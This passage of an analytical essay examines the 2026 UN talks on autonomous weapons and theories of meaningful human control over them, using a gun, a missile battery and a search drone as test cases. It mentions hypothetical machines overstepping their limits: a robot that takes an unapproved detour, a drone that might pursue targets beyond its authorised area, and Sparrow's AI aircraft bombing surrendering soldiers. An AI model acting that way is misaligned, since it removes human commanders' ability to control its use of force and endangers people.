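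During the group's final session, before the adoption, delegates debated language under which people would be able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. The example is persuasive for missiles but less so for a gun robot guarding a road, since soldiers on foot may take minutes to come into range. Bangladesh had the opposite concern, that a draft reference to exercising control "directly or indirectly" could make human involvement remote or merely procedural.

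The campaign organisation Human Rights Watch lists what was dropped from the final version and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, adds that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment in particular. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

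| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that applies to use | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethical considerations | States should give them due regard | No reference |
| Design and development | Covered alongside use | No reference |
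| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No such requirement, but the July 2026 draft had one | No reference |

In den Bosch seems to describe the scope of the law slightly more broadly than Human Rights Watch does, since "international law applicable in armed conflict" may cover more than humanitarian law. Under either description, the reference to law is narrower than the one in December.

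On 3 September, In den Bosch himself also cut the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut but did not block the text.

Dropping predictability and the three related terms probably matters most to the weapon's operator. Sari had read the terms to mean that an army may let a machine do part of the work of verifying a target only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will do it and account for the result afterwards. The ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit partly overlaps with these terms, and it was apparently still in the text hours before adoption. But a weapon's overall effects can be foreseeable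 even if nobody can explain why it selected one target over another.

### The November review conference

Before the review conference of 16–21 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states open negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

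Counts of support vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that 130 countries have at some point endorsed a binding instrument. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries that supported moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 parties, which is a majority, but the convention requires consensus.

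The conference ended in a compromise, with states agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference president as saying that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Diplomats told InfoCom that Russian objections over procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

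The experts are now to produce an instrument, whereas their previous task was only to write elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty remained open. However, the states that kept "negotiate" out of the mandate can also block a binding result. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that the group should remain a forum for discussion, and Austria had warned that another round of deliberation would settle nothing.

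Supporters of a treaty have a way around the veto. Stop Killer Robots points out that, under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. A majority is 65 states, and 70 have already said they want negotiations. However, some of those 70 might not want to negotiate without the main military powers, and a protocol would not bind a state that refused to join it.

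### The Red Cross proposal and the reply that existing law suffices

The ICRC wants a treaty with two tiers. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people, and restrict all the others. The September text follows this structure in outline but lacks the ban on targeting people. The ICRC had asked for that ban in August in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ban would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC fears that such weapons would endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, that police forces would adopt them, and that armed groups or criminals would obtain them.

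In the second tier, armies could use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC explains this restriction with the example of a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries troops but may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's status is much less likely to change. The ICRC would also limit the duration, area and scale of use.

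At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia repeated its position that existing law is enough. Its delegate saw no convincing reason for further restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law is meant to prevent. The United States also considers existing law sufficient and prefers national guidelines to a treaty, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. States that disagree see gaps in accountability, because the law places duties on people and a machine may have made the choice that went wrong.

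Russia and the United States have a point about the drafts, because the December prohibitions mostly repeated what armies must already do. For example, it is already illegal for a robot to shoot a surrendering soldier, whatever its software. The ICRC makes nearly the same observation when it asks for additions so that the text does "not merely restate" humanitarian law.

The argument is weaker on who must verify the target, because experts read the existing law differently. The ICRC holds that people must judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon. Sari replies that the duty applies to the particular person or object under attack, which nobody can know at activation if the machine will choose it later. He cites the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. People decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets and load a library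 of their signals, but the weapon finds and confirms the individual radar. Sari argues that if the law required humans to do every part of that work, it would forbid all autonomous weapons, which the ICRC does not claim.

The ICRC could answer that tight limits make a judgment in advance realistic. This seems right for radars but is much less plausible for people on a road, which helps to explain why the ICRC would ban use against people and only restrict use against radars. An officer deciding whether to switch on a weapon still needs to know which reading applies, and the position that "existing law suffices" does not settle that.

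### Does any of this require approval of each attack?

The draft does not require a person to approve each engagement. The measure that comes closest, from December, calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", including for the weapon's selection and engagement of targets. Sari finds two possible meanings in it: a human must be accountable for the assessment, or a human must make it personally. Even under the stricter meaning, the human could make the assessment before switching the weapon on, which is when the ICRC thinks it has to happen. The draft also limits the number of engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every one.

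Some states wanted more, including Bangladesh, which argued that human control should extend to determining the specific targets. But the ICRC told delegates that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, only over its effects in a specific attack. Before the adoption, Türkiye said the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" and asked for its statement to go on the record.

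An officer who had studied a road and activated a self-firing Droid there for two hours could therefore plausibly claim to have followed the September text, even if the robot shot several soldiers whom nobody had individually approved. The ICRC's proposed ban would prohibit such an attack. Armies could still let machines choose tanks and radars as targets, but a robot could fire on people only if a human had selected them.

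## What makes human control meaningful

In September 2026 states settled on the phrase "control and human judgment". Most of the theory about what such a phrase should require concerns an older one, "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 coined in 2013. The group shares its name with the treaty article that obliges states to review whether new weapons are legal.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to two inconsistent British statements. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step",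 and would be legal if the software properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

Article 36 thought that "human control" was too easy a promise. Nobody expects to use a weapon without setting some limits on its mission, so in a thin sense every weapon is under human control. The group added "meaningful" to mark a higher threshold and "over individual attacks" to say what people had to control. It named three requirements:

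- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason an object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there.
- **Action.** A human operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The phrase spread quickly. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, it became a major theme of the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, which delegations from 87 countries attended in May 2014. Five European countries, among them Germany and Norway, firmly backed a rule that people must control each attack. Others used Article 36's phrase but dropped "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people who used the shorter phrase might mean control over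 a weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

In a background paper for the 2016 talks, Article 36 (2016) replaced the original three elements with four. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the surroundings. People should judge and act in good time, with some potential to intervene later. Those who make and maintain the weapon should be accountable, as well as the commander. Article 36 kept the "positive step" as a human choice to activate the weapon.

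### Why pressing a button is not enough

A person can fire every shot from a weapon without having meaningful control over it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Asaro, in which a person sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light comes on. The person knows nothing about the target or what the shot will do, and the same people would die if a wire replaced the person.

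Theorists agree that pressing "fire" on a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes (2016) made this one of their two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. Their other premise was that most people find a machine that applies force with no human control at all unacceptable.

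A person can have meaningful control over a weapon while relying on information from a computer. Horowitz and Scharre compare the button-presser with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. Sensors and processors provide everything on the pilot's screen, and a computer guides the missile after launch. But the pilot combines what is on the screen with knowledge of the missile, the likely targets and the wider situation, and can decide not to fire. Both people may press the button in the same way, so knowing only that a human authorised the shot is not enough to tell which kind of authorisation it was.

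### Three weapons to test the theories on

The theories of control are easier to compare when applied to the same weapons:

- **The gun.** An operator watches a road through the cameras of a Droid TW 12.7 and fires its machine gun by remote control. The human is in the loop.
- **The battery.** A missile-defence battery protects a base. Its crew have set it to automatic, so it detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself while they watch and can switch it off. The human is on the loop.
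- **The drone.** An officer releases a drone to search ten square kilometres for an hour and dive on any armoured vehicle it recognises. Nobody can contact it after launch, so the human is out of the loop.

The gun meets Article 36's criteria if the operator can see enough of the road and knows why any figure on the screen might be a target. The battery is harder to judge. The group accepts that one attack may involve several objects, so switching the battery on against a single salvo could count as one attack that a person started. If the battery stays on for a week, the crew would have to reconsider whether force was justified for each new engagement.

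The drone probably fails the test of meaningful human control. Article 36 argued in 2016 that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer search always mean less control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's own aims may change. The group would accept an attack on several fighting vehicles in a confined area that the commander knows well. It did not say how far apart the vehicles could be before the commander knew too little about the area.

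### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) give the fullest philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from "guidance control", an idea that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in the debate on free will. Roughly, people control what they do if the process behind the action is their own and responds to reasons. Someone acting under a compulsion lacks this control because they would not have stopped even if there had been good reason to.

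Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set two design conditions for meaningful human control. Under **tracking**, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under **tracing**, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understands the outcome's moral significance.

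The system here can include the operator. If a soldier on the road drops his rifle and raises his hands, the Droid's operator sees a reason not to shoot and holds fire, so the gun and operator together track that reason. They would no longer track it if the operator simply fired whenever the light came on, because it would come on for a surrendering soldier too. Few reasons matter for the battery. An incoming missile is a reason to fire, and a passing airliner is a reason not to. The battery could plausibly meet the tracking condition in closed airspace, but it would still fail the tracing condition if neither the crew nor the engineers understood how it would behave there.

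The drone fails the tracking condition because it does not react when a crew climb out of their vehicle to surrender, which gives the officer a reason to call off the attack. It may still pass the tracing condition, since the officer who launched it can be identified, may have known its blind spots and can be held responsible. An army may therefore be able to name the person responsible for an attack even though nobody could control how it unfolded. The two conditions separate responsibility from control, which official assurances tend to treat as the same thing.

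Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to morally relevant changes. Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, replies that the same argument would wrongly imply that people do not control simple devices. A thermostat set to 72°F does not respond to moral reasons either. If its owner forgets that a visiting colleague falls ill in cold rooms, the room will be too cold for the colleague, but the owner is at fault for forgetting and has not lost control of the thermostat. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but is criminally negligent.

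The thermostat example is a good reply to the view that a device must itself grasp moral reasons, but it is less effective for the drone. The thermostat's owner knew about the visitor and could have set it differently that morning, while the officer could not have known at launch that a particular crew would surrender forty minutes later. Tracking is useful for this kind of case, in which the reason appears after the last moment when a person could act on it.

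### Levels of supervision

The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a ladder of five levels of human supervision. In the slightly modified form used by the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, it runs as follows:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
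4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The ladder is more precise than the loop terms, since a human is in the loop on all of its first three levels. The Droid's operator is on level 1 when searching the road unaided, on level 2 when choosing among several figures that software has marked with boxes, and on level 3 when answering yes or no about one of them. The battery is on level 4 and the drone on level 5.

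A level describes how a person and a machine divide the work, but not how well the person does their share. An operator at level 3 who approves everything may contribute less than a level 4 crew chief who knows the battery well and switches it off as soon as an unexpected aircraft appears.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use the ladder to argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. From the moral and legal case against autonomous weapons, they derive three jobs for the human: to catch errors before they harm civilians, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. How much supervision these jobs need depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Defending a base against missiles needs less supervision than hunting soldiers in a town. A weapon that learns, swarms or circles for a long time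 needs more because it is less predictable.

The proposed default is level 1 or 2 for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, each written as an if–then rule. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and works in surroundings with few surprises, a supervisor with a veto is enough. This rule would permit the battery. Approval of a single proposed target could be enough for an attack planned in advance, or for an attack on people in places with no civilians, such as the high seas or some deserts.

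If the Droid's software proposes one figure at a time, and civilians also use the road, a gun operator who only answers yes or no falls short of the default, even though a human authorises every shot. The operator would have to pick the target. This is the strictest requirement for the gun under any of these theories, and it makes sense if one worries that people tend to accept what a machine proposes.

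Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 autonomy, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement, unless the limits on time and space are so tight that a human effectively chooses the target. They would let someone fire a salvo of missiles at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but not send a missile to search an area for tanks. They cite the British Brimstone missile in support. An early version could only find targets by itself, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let crews select the target with a laser.

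### Informed decisions and a tested weapon

Horowitz and Scharre worked in the opposite direction. Instead of deriving a standard from moral principles, they looked at how soldiers, pilots and sailors already use weapons and asked what the acceptable cases have in common. Horowitz later had the job of updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, and the approach is similar. They found three components:

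- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its users, so that the users can control it effectively.

Meaningful human control doesn't require any one person to have all the information. In a planned air strike, lawyers and staff officers may choose the target while the pilot only delivers the bomb, and each person is responsible for their own part.

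The gun is under meaningful human control if its operator is trained and well informed. The defensive battery also qualifies. People set the rules of engagement for such systems, decide when to switch them on and watch them work. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with these systems, which had been in service for decades without much controversy.

The drone could also pass, because the two authors accept weapons that nobody can recall, provided that trained users understand how they behave. Much would depend on where it is used. An officer who sends the drone over an empty desert where only enemy armour is moving may well know enough, but would be guessing over farmland at harvest time.

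| Theory | Gun | Battery | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes if the operator is well informed | Passes if people reconsider its use often enough | Probably fails |
| Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven | Passes if the operator can respond to what happens | Could pass in closed airspace | Fails tracking, may pass tracing |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes if the operator picks the target, but may fail if the operator only approves it | Passes if states agree on an exception | Fails |
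| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the operator is trained and well informed | Passes | Could pass in simple surroundings |

The theories differ least on the battery, which has no human in the loop, and most on the drone. Their main difference is therefore over how long a judgment remains valid after a person makes it.

### Operator, commander or designer

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, begins an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point with an imagined strike. A drone spots enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission to fire. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco calls it a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control. Developers had built the drone, and a planner had authorised it to strike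 in remote areas. Somebody had also decided that it could fire without an answer, and no operator could correct that decision in fifteen seconds.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends this by treating control as a chain of human judgments across a weapon's life. Designers choose the training data and the screen layout, and unrepresentative data can make a weapon repeatedly misidentify one kind of target. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon at all, and set limits on area, time and type of target. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it when necessary. But they tire, trust the machine too much and may face events that move too fast for them, so in some ways they have the least control of the three. The article advises states to specify who exercises judgment, where and when, instead of giving general assurances.

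Wood reaches a similar conclusion using the writer Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks it is enough for people to be in the policy loop. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent officer would keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are asleep but enemy tanks are still in the field. The weapon then extends the officer's will even though nobody is watching it. Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets to people who have stopped thinking for themselves. They approve every strike, but he says they have "offloaded" their will to the machine. On this view, the drone could be under better human control than the gun.

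Human rights campaigners want control closer to the strike. Human Rights Watch (2016) insisted that people control individual attacks and not only overall operations. Article 36 argued that if a judgment made during planning can cover everything that follows, armies will be tempted to treat larger and larger operations as one "attack". The same theory that permits the drone's hour could then permit a day. A commander might correctly judge that a week-long operation will do more good than harm overall, even though some of the strikes within it are unlawful.

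The camps are closer than they sound. Wood notes that Heather Roff, co-author of the 2016 briefing on the fire button, wrote in 2024 that meaningful human control had never meant direct physical control. Trabucco does not claim that good decisions at every stage add up to meaningful control. Designers and commanders can make a weapon much safer than any operator could by reacting at the last second, but they cannot respond to something that happens after launch. The later stages therefore matter more where the situation can change quickly. A gun on a road that civilians use needs a lot of human judgment at those stages, while a battery facing missiles over the sea needs little.

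### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace the idea of control with one modelled on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. The commander states an intent and sets limits. The machine acts within those limits and reports back, and the unit as a whole provides the checks. They consider it self-defeating to build autonomous machines and then supervise them so closely that the autonomy is useless, especially when an enemy is jamming the radio link.

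They illustrate this with a fictional support robot that evacuates an unconscious soldier. The robot offers the commander three routes, and the commander picks a partly concealed one. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey, the robot must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The robot sends a message, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway because the intent was to save the soldier's life. The commander approves the detour when the robot is partway through it.

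Hepworth and colleagues present this as the concept working well, and for an ambulance it probably is, since waiting by the tree could kill the patient. The same behaviour is alarming in an armed drone. Suppose the officer had told the drone to report back before attacking anything outside its ten square kilometres, and it lost contact as a column of vehicles crossed the boundary. If it inferred from the officer's intent that it should pursue them, it would be extending its own authority to kill. Mission command also relies on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues concede does not apply to machines as it does to people. Their proposal could suit the battery, whose limits are simple to state, but for attacks on people it would need limits that the machine may never relax by itself.

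### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" might become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. Ten years later Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, found in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the phrase still did not provide a clear and enforceable standard. Zamani examined the elements that states had listed for the UN Secretary-General in 2024, which include enough information, limits on targets, duration and area, and the ability to interrupt the weapon. Such a list mixes legal aims with technical features and treats very different weapons alike. Many munitions cannot be recalled after launch, although it is easy to establish who launched them. Zamani thinks the phrase works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than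 as a test on the battlefield. The United States goes further and argues that a focus on "control" obscures the real problems.

Article 36 has described "meaningful human control" as a "placeholder". It answers critics by arguing that any substitute would be just as vague, since "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" also leave open how much control is enough. This is a fair reply to the United States, whose own directive relies on "appropriate" without defining it. But in making it, Article 36 concedes that the phrase alone does not settle the question, and soldiers would need a more specific rule to follow.

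A vague standard can still be usable, however. The law forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and armies still apply the rule. "Meaningful human control" is usable if someone can translate it into questions with answers. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, does this by linking five elements. Awareness of the weapon and the situation helps people match the weapon to the target and limit the conditions in which it operates. These steps make the result predictable, and it is fair to hold a commander accountable for a result they could predict. An investigator could ask the officer who launched the drone about each element in turn, including what the drone could recognise, who else was in the area and why the officer chose an hour.

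### Does it add anything to existing law?

Trabucco doubts that Article 36's original requirements make human control meaningful. The law already obliges attackers to gather information about the target and the likely effects. Accountability matters after an attack but does not change how the weapon behaves during one. Only the requirement that a human take a positive step is new, and in Trabucco's view it gives up the main advantage of autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre ask those who want a separate legal principle what problem would remain if a weapon could be used in full compliance with the law of war.

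The moral argument for human control is that people should make decisions to kill, however good a machine's record is. Article 36 makes another argument, which does not depend on moral claims about machines. The law requires people to judge each attack but does not say how large an attack can be. Two officers could accept every existing rule and still disagree about whether the drone's hour is one attack, judged at launch, or several attacks, most of which nobody judged. Requiring meaningful human control over individual attacks would at least force states to settle what counts as one attack. Trabucco is right that much of the rest of the requirement repeats existing duties.

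### Could any army meet the standard?

Some definitions of meaningful human control are impossible to meet. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly stopping the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that no commander has had full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone could never be recalled after it was launched. Because the proposed standard also rules out weapons as old as the sling, it cannot explain what is new about autonomous weapons.

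Wood makes a related complaint, that requiring control over "individual attacks" is a ban in disguise. If each missile that the battery shoots down is a separate attack, people would have to give up a defence that hardly anyone objects to. The phrase can be read that way, but Article 36 said in both 2013 and 2016 that an attack may include several targets. The group also asked for "adequate" awareness, the word Horowitz and Scharre prefer, rather than full awareness.

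The demand for a way to stop the attack is also more reasonable than the stone example suggests. A stone is in the air for a few seconds and lands roughly where the thrower aimed it, so there is little to gain from recalling it. The drone searches for an hour, during which people below can surrender or flee and others can arrive. Article 36 suggested that a weapon operating over a longer period may need some means of timely intervention. An army that cannot keep a radio link to its drone could still reduce the problem by cutting the search to a few minutes, or by waiting to launch until someone has found the vehicles.

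## Arguments for and against requiring a human to authorise force

People who want humans to control armed robots often run three claims together:

- **Approval:** a human must approve each attack.
- **Responsibility:** a human must be responsible for each attack.
- **No machine targeting of people:** a machine must not choose a human being as its target.

A system can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the others, so an argument for one may do little to support the rest. When a missile-defence battery runs on automatic, nobody approves the individual interceptions, but the commander can answer for them and the targets are not people. An operator who approves every shot the Droid fires may still have a good excuse for killing a farmer if the software had labelled the farmer a soldier.

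### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It detected the surrender and perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow, a philosopher, asks who should stand trial here. The argument runs as follows:

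1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned the army of the risk or if the machine has since learned to act in ways they could not predict.
3. The commander cannot, because the order to deploy the machine did not determine whom it would attack.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.
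5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the minimum respect an army owes its enemies, whose families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be blamed.

The premise about the commander is the weakest. An artillery officer can't know exactly where each shell will land but is still responsible for the deaths, because giving the order to fire meant accepting that risk. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning applies to weapons that are merely unpredictable, including the autonomous weapons of 2007. He sees a gap in responsibility only when a machine makes its own choices in some stronger sense, which he admits is hard to specify. According to *Warfare*, no such machine exists yet, and whoever switches on today's weapons is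 a better candidate for blame than the weapon. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument even in principle.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible. They propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A general who volunteered could hardly complain that being held responsible was unfair. But accepting responsibility would not give the general any more influence over the machine, and a victim's family might see the general as only a scapegoat.

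A gap in criminal law is harder to close. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a jammed drone kills people unforeseeably. The article's example is a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. The operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim". The example is weaker than it looks, because the drone seems to have had a flight failure rather than a targeting failure. An ordinary rocket that fell short would raise the same question about intent.

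Human approval does not fully solve the problem either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses artificial intelligence to mark each aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear how much of the decision was the pilot's.

### The dignity argument

Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that machines should not choose targets, even if they can do so properly. In Heyns's view, everyone has a right to be treated as an irreplaceable individual, including a soldier whom the law allows an enemy to kill. To respect that right, whoever decides to kill must understand what a life is worth. A machine cannot understand this, so its decision to kill someone violates that person's dignity even if the target is lawful.

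This argument does not depend on error rates. Heyns would object to a self-firing Droid even if it wrongly shot only one civilian for every ten that soldiers would have shot in the same positions, or if it never shot a civilian.

He compares programming such a weapon to passing a law with a mandatory death penalty. In both cases somebody decides beforehand that everyone who fits a description must die, and nobody considers the particular person. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner to be shot down. The court reasoned in part that shooting down the plane would violate the dignity of the people on board, although it might save others on the ground.

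A human attacker can also show mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety instead of shooting it down. Heyns describes two barriers to killing in war. The attack must be lawful, and a person must also think it is warranted, which is the barrier an autonomous weapon removes.

Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that officers can pass on the authority to use force only to another responsible person, whom they must then supervise. Asaro concludes that nobody can give this authority to a machine, because a machine is not a responsible person. Asaro wants a treaty to require an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force". The person deciding would need time, training and information.

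Critics reply that ordinary weapons fail the same test. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later article by Sparrow, calls the moral contrast between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. A howitzer crew shelling a map reference does not consider its victims as individuals, and the victims cannot plead with the crew. Heyns concedes that most targets in modern war have no real chance to appeal to anyone's humanity, but he thinks the mere possibility matters.

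If machines did make fewer mistakes, a ban meant to protect the dignity of soldiers would also lead to the deaths of civilians whom the machines would have spared. Heyns accepts this and compares the ban to the one on torture, which holds even where torture might save people. But someone who escapes torture is clearly better off, whereas a soldier whom a machine may not shoot might still be shot dead by a person.

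The possibility of mercy is the argument least weakened by these replies. It matters little for a howitzer with a range of 20 km, but much more for the Droid, whose operator sees the target on a screen and can decide not to fire.

### The argument from legal judgment

The proportionality rule sets no figure for "excessive" civilian harm. Lawyers refer instead to common sense, good faith and what a reasonable commander would do. If only a person can make such judgments, a person must make them before each attack.

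Telling civilians from fighters can be just as difficult. Asaro uses the Red Cross guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking part in the fighting. Their act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be intended to help one side against the other. A camera could show the Droid's software that a villager is carrying a crate towards a trench, but not whether the crate holds ammunition or bread, or whether soldiers have forced the villager to carry it.

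This argument has two versions. The first is that machines judge badly, an objection that better machines would answer. Heyns suggests a test in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell whether a human or a machine chose the targets. A machine that consistently matched or beat the humans would pass. The second version is that the law reserves these judgments for people, however well machines perform, as the ICRC holds.

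Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, extends his point about verifying targets to proportionality. An officer who launches a drone to search for armoured vehicles cannot yet weigh the harm to civilians, because the drone might find a vehicle in an empty field or one beside a farmhouse. Sari sees three ways to comply with the law:

- The drone sends what it sees to a person, who makes the judgment. This slows the attack and needs a working link.
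- The drone makes the judgment itself, which Sari thinks is beyond current systems.
- The drone breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This asks less of the technology but makes the weapon much less useful, and civilian property is harder to avoid than civilians.

Heyns gives a partial reply by arguing that the law assesses an attack as a whole, not each shot. An officer who sends a weapon to a place without civilians has already made the important judgment, whatever the weapon does there. The legal argument for requiring human approval just before a strike is therefore strongest where civilians might appear or soldiers might surrender.

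### Cheaper wars and faster ones

Asaro argues that robots make war politically easier, because leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may be more willing to fight. Heyns worries that, in the longer term, people who no longer do the killing will have less reason to prevent the next war.

This concern is serious, but it is a poor argument for requiring human approval. The Droid's operator was already far from the fighting and would have been no safer if the robot had chosen its own targets. Drones flown from another continent put their operators at even less risk. If accepted, the argument supports limits on remote weapons in general.

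The escalation argument is more specific to autonomy. A machine could open fire when no political leader wanted a fight, and the other side's machines could respond before anyone understood what had happened. Asaro compares this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points in the Dow Jones index. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* also lists failures that cascade "at machine speed" among the military objections.

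Human approval would interrupt such a chain, but so might cruder measures, such as keeping self-firing weapons away from tense borders or making them stop after a fixed number of shots. These measures would work less well between two fleets that already face each other, because even a few shots could start a war. The flash crash is also only an analogy, which shows that automated systems can drive each other to extremes but gives little evidence of how often weapons would do so.

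### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots might come to obey humanitarian law better than human soldiers do. Soldiers still commit war crimes out of fear, anger, revenge and confusion, despite 150 years of such law. A robot has none of these emotions and need not protect itself. If robots did obey the law better, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

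Arkin cites a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army surgeon general's office. Fewer than half agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. *Warfare* cites research finding that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines would not report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

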